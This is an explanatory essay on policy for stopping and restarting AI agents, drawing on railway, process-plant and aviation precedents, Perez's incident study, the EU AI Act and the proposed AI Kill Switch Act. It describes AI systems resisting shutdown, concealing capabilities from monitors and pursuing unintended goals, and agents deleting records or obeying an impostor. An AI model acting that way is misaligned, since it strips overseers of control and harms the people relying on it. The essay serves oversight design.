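Some evidence suggests that records like this affect decisions. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky saw staff consider requests for exemptions from the company's classifiers. People often objected that they would have to explain any change in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk but did not rule any of them out. This is one insider's observation, and a record that nobody reads would probably have much less effect. The firm could therefore send the list of exceptions to all its team managers every month, including those whose requests it refused.

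The list of exceptions can also reveal problems with the criteria. If most exceptions go to senior staff, the process is rewarding rank. If administrators grant a dozen exceptions for the same kind of work and nothing goes wrong, they should consider testing the agent properly on that work and restoring access for everyone who does it.

Such a review has to cover the pressure as well as the paperwork. After the Columbia accident, NASA's leaders concentrated on the 15 changes that the board had recommended making before the next flight. In a report published by SpaceRef, some reviewers of that effort thought NASA had missed opportunities to address the organisational habits behind the accident. The firm could make the same mistake by completing every test on its list while keeping a deadline that its teams can meet only with the agent.

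## Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

At the 200-person firm, the head of security decides whether the deadline team gets its agent back. But an employee who sees the agent deleting records shouldn't have to find the head of security before stopping it. Organisations that run dangerous equipment often let many people stop a system but very few restart it.

Suppose five people can see what an agent is doing, and each has a 30% chance of noticing when it goes wrong. If any of them may stop it, the chance that somebody does is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% if only one may. Letting any of the five restart the agent is risky for the same reason. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that the repair worked, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.9⁵). If two specific people have to agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, or somewhat more in practice,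 because they will probably have read the same repair report.

Stopping an agent also requires less knowledge than restarting it. The person stopping it only has to see that something is wrong, and may have seconds to act. Before anyone restarts it, they have to know why it went wrong and whether that could happen again, but they usually have more time to find out.

### Escalators, railways and process plants

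*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, compares AI agents with three older technologies. The simplest is the escalator, which anyone may stop because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. London's transport byelaws deter misuse of the stop button with a fine. But permission alone doesn't make people act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

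A bystander who stops an escalator has no authority to restart it. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, releasing the stop button must not restart a machine. It only allows a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command.

On a railway, a stopped train can endanger the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, drivers, guards and gatekeepers therefore had detonators, small charges they could fix to the rail to explode under a passing wheel. This let many people stop a train. A driver who heard a detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The same rule would suit an AI agent, which should not take silence from its monitor as permission to carry on as normal.

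A firm that lets users report an agent but not stop it should tell them at once that somebody has received the report. Train passengers have similarly limited power. On current carriages, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get off safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers.

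Process plants restrict who may shut them down much more, because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill them, but this doesn't let them shut the plant down. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

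The federal safety standard for these plants also requires employers to have written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant, a pre-startup safety review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the operating and emergency procedures are adequate, and that the operators have completed their training. This review is a useful model for restarting a repaired agent. It is less useful when nobody has found the cause of the incident, because the standard doesn't require a review when a plant restarts without significant modification.

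The firm should also name one person who has to approve any change to the systems that keep a stopped agent from running, because a change made for another reason can undo the stop. In July 2013 a train driver parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. After an agent incident, an engineer could similarly restart a paused queue to free another team's work and set the agent running again.

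### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has one of the most developed restart procedures. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, before investigators had found the cause. Aircraft already in the air could fly only to their next planned landing.

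The return took twenty months. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 but issued a directive with conditions that each aircraft had to meet before it flew again. The main steps were:

1. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly.
2. The FAA reviewed and approved the new design.
3. Airlines installed the software on each aircraft, rerouted some wiring, tested the sensors and made a flight without passengers.
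4. Pilots completed new training, including time in a simulator.

The FAA's approval of the repaired design did not by itself return any aircraft to service, because a good design can still be badly installed. The firm could also decide in two steps, with the head of security approving the repaired agent once and someone then checking the credentials, monitors and stop controls for each team that gets it back.

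Perez notes that the FAA didn't set a date for the return or require the accident investigations to be complete. The same was true in 2013, when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Boeing enclosed the battery so that a fire couldn't spread, and the aircraft flew again before investigators had determined why the batteries failed. Similarly, narrowing an agent's credential may justify limited use while the cause is uncertain, as long as the new limit would contain the harm whatever the cause.

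The comparison has limits. Conventional flight software is far more predictable than a language model, so tests on a repaired aircraft can establish more than tests on a repaired agent. The FAA was also not a neutral judge, since it had certified the original design and was the last of the main regulators to ground it. Other regulators made their own decisions about the aircraft's return, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

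### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped.

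Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, what most people would call a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

The study counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so the 80% includes systems that were withdrawn after the harm had ended. In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study recorded no stop because the collision was already over.

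No incident fell into the category of impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but something was missing. The study divided these between missing authority, where the technical means existed but nobody had the legal power to require their use, and missing technology:

| Type of system | Missing authority | Missing technology |
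|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Overall, authority was missing in 80% of these cases, but agentic systems more often lacked the technology to stop them. This fits the PocketOS deletion, where several companies had the authority to stop the agent but none could do so in nine seconds. However, the agentic row contains only 35 incidents, and of the 30 cases of missing technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, far too few to support a general conclusion about them.

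The overall share of cases with missing authority, 80%, also depends on how the study classified fake images, videos and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. The study set a rule in advance to count these as cases of missing authority, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a legal right to have the content removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as missing technology instead, the share would fall to 41%. Leaving them out gives 67%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice.

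The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only about 60%. They often disagreed when an operator could have switched off its own system but nobody could have forced the operator to do so. Perez also reviewed 24 cases in which the models had agreed, and changed the answers in five. He had deliberately picked harder cases, so the error rate across the whole study may be lower, but the five changes show that two models can make the same mistake.

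The finding that most recorded harms ran their course is better supported, because Perez resolved most of the remaining disagreements against his own argument. Resolving them in its favor raises the share to about 86%. But the database covers only reported incidents, and a firm that quietly stops an agent before it does damage has little reason to report it. The study also didn't examine how stopped systems came back into use.

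### What forty laws, standards and policies require

*The Law of Stop* also surveys forty sets of rules for AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. Thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots, which makes such requirements look rarer than they are. Counting those laws as one would make it seven out of 28.

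Three of the seven provide for stopping an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's law lets government agencies require suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident. Reassessment comes closest to a restart procedure, but according to Perez, no instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need.

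The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The company using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, assigns that person. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its own use of the system and notify the provider or distributor and the regulator.

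The regulator can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. The regulator has no power to press the stop button itself, and the provider may have up to 15 working days to comply.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is a serious gap for agents. If an overseer stops an agent after 40 of its 500 database changes, reaching a safe state might mean keeping the 40, undoing them or completing all 500, depending on what the changes do. The Act also doesn't set conditions for resuming use after a deployer has suspended a system. Presumably the deployer may restart it once it no longer has reason to consider the system risky, which leaves the decision to a company that wants the system back.

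These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an EU amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the rules probably won't cover an ordinary coding agent like the 200-person firm's.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No AI-specific law in force in the United States lets an official halt a running AI system. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone was an export control that covered only access by foreign nationals. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create a power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Perez reports that the House referred it to a subcommittee and that it had not become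 law by early October. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and that offer it to others. These companies would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after what the bill calls a covered incident, which means one of the following:

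- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

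The bill's definition of loss of control sets no minimum amount of damage, so an official might apply it to a fairly small incident. But the bill excludes events during structured testing. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), yet that breach began in a structured test and ended in another company's systems. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the bill would have covered it.

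A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify the company's compliance. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill's provisions for ending a stop are much less detailed. The order has no time limit, and the bill doesn't set conditions for restarting. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request fails if there is no decision by then. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

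These are ways to argue that the order was wrong. They are poorly suited to a company that accepts the order, repairs the system and wants permission to restart, since few companies could finish and test a serious repair within 48 hours. The Secretary could presumably lift the order after seeing good evidence, but the bill doesn't require a decision on that evidence. As in the June withdrawal, a company might learn the conditions for restarting only by negotiating. A simple amendment could require every order to list the evidence needed for a restart, and could give the Secretary a deadline for judging it.

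### Whether governments should be able to order a stop

Supporters argue that a company may be unable or unwilling to stop a profitable system. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* says that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu said in his statement announcing the bill, quoted by Roll Call, that the government needs "clear authority and process". A legal process would also make the decision more accountable. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress and defend it in court if challenged, whereas a company can keep a system running without telling anyone.

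The claim that government would act faster is weaker. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that an incident had occurred. That would be too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. An order might have helped in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, but only if officials had known whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI itself didn't know. A government power is therefore most useful when the danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act, or when several companies have to act together. Volunteers from many companies fought the Conficker computer worm from 2008, and one later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything".

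Opponents can point to the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion in 2010 as a case where a government stopped too much. The US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months, but a federal court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez cites research that found that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and notes that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to stop every customer's copy of an agent could rest on the same mistake if the fault comes from how one customer set it up.

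Officials may also lack the evidence to judge. The developer usually designs the tests of its model, holds the results and understands them best, but it also has a strong interest in keeping the model available. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. This would help officials decide both whether to stop an agent and whether to restart it, but evaluators would need access before an incident because they could hardly learn a new system in the hours after one.

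A stop can also harm people who depend on the system. TechRepublic notes that the bill raises continuity concerns for businesses. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The section on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. This is a good idea even without a government stop power, because a vendor's ordinary outage could cause the same harm.

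Perez also proposes that emergency orders should expire after a short period unless the government renews them with fresh evidence, and should specify who may certify that the conditions for restarting are met. Expiry would protect companies from orders that officials have forgotten or no longer have grounds for. But it could return an unrepaired agent to service because an agency missed a date. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, which was clearly safer in that case. The conditions for restarting therefore matter more than the expiry date, and a government seeking to renew its order should be able to cite the company's failure to meet them.

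### Dividing the powers inside a company

The 200-person firm doesn't need a law to divide these powers among its own staff. Besides the users, the security team and the vendor, it should have an agent owner, a manager who is responsible for what the agent does and for the work that depends on it. The firm could divide the powers like this:

| Who | What they may stop | Their part in a restart |
|---|---|---|
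| User | Their own session, and the agent for everyone until the security team has looked | Can request it and report problems |
| Agent owner | The agent, for any team | Provides evidence that the repair works and estimates the cost of waiting |
| Security team | The agent and every account, tool or connection it uses | Checks the evidence, and its head approves or refuses |
| Vendor | The model or harness, for one customer or all of them | Restores its own service, without reopening the firm's systems |

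The costs in the earlier example justify letting any user stop the agent, even though 200 people rely on it. An hour without the agent costs the firm about $11,000, while the damage to the shared system would cost $2 million. If a stop came early enough to prevent the damage, hour-long stops would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 180 were real. Some people will misuse the power. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. At the firm, users are colleagues with named accounts, so the security team can find out who stopped the agent and ask why.

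Work that is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a customer's money, needs a different rule for who may stop the agent. The agent owner knows this work best and should mark it in advance. Users could then raise an alarm, and a trained person would bring the task to a safe point before stopping it, much as an operator would at a process plant.

Stop orders need some protection against impostors too. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Users should therefore stop the agent through an external control that checks who they are, rather than by messaging it, and the agent should have no say in whether the order is valid.

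The agent owner shouldn't approve a restart, because the owner is responsible for the work that the shutdown is delaying. But the security team may not know enough about that work to judge whether an odd change to a database is an error, so it needs the owner's evidence. If the owner and the head of security disagree, the agent stays off until somebody senior to both has read the evidence and signed a decision.

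The vendor may restore service to all its customers at the same time, long before the firm has finished its repair. If the firm keeps the agent's credentials disabled on its side until the head of security approves, restarting the agent requires both companies, though either can stop it alone.

Because so few people can approve a restart, the firm also has to make sure one of them is available. If the head of security is on a flight when the deadline team's manager calls, somebody will look for another way to turn the agent on. The firm should name a deputy in advance, from outside the teams that use the agent most, and have that person make the restart decision in at least one drill.
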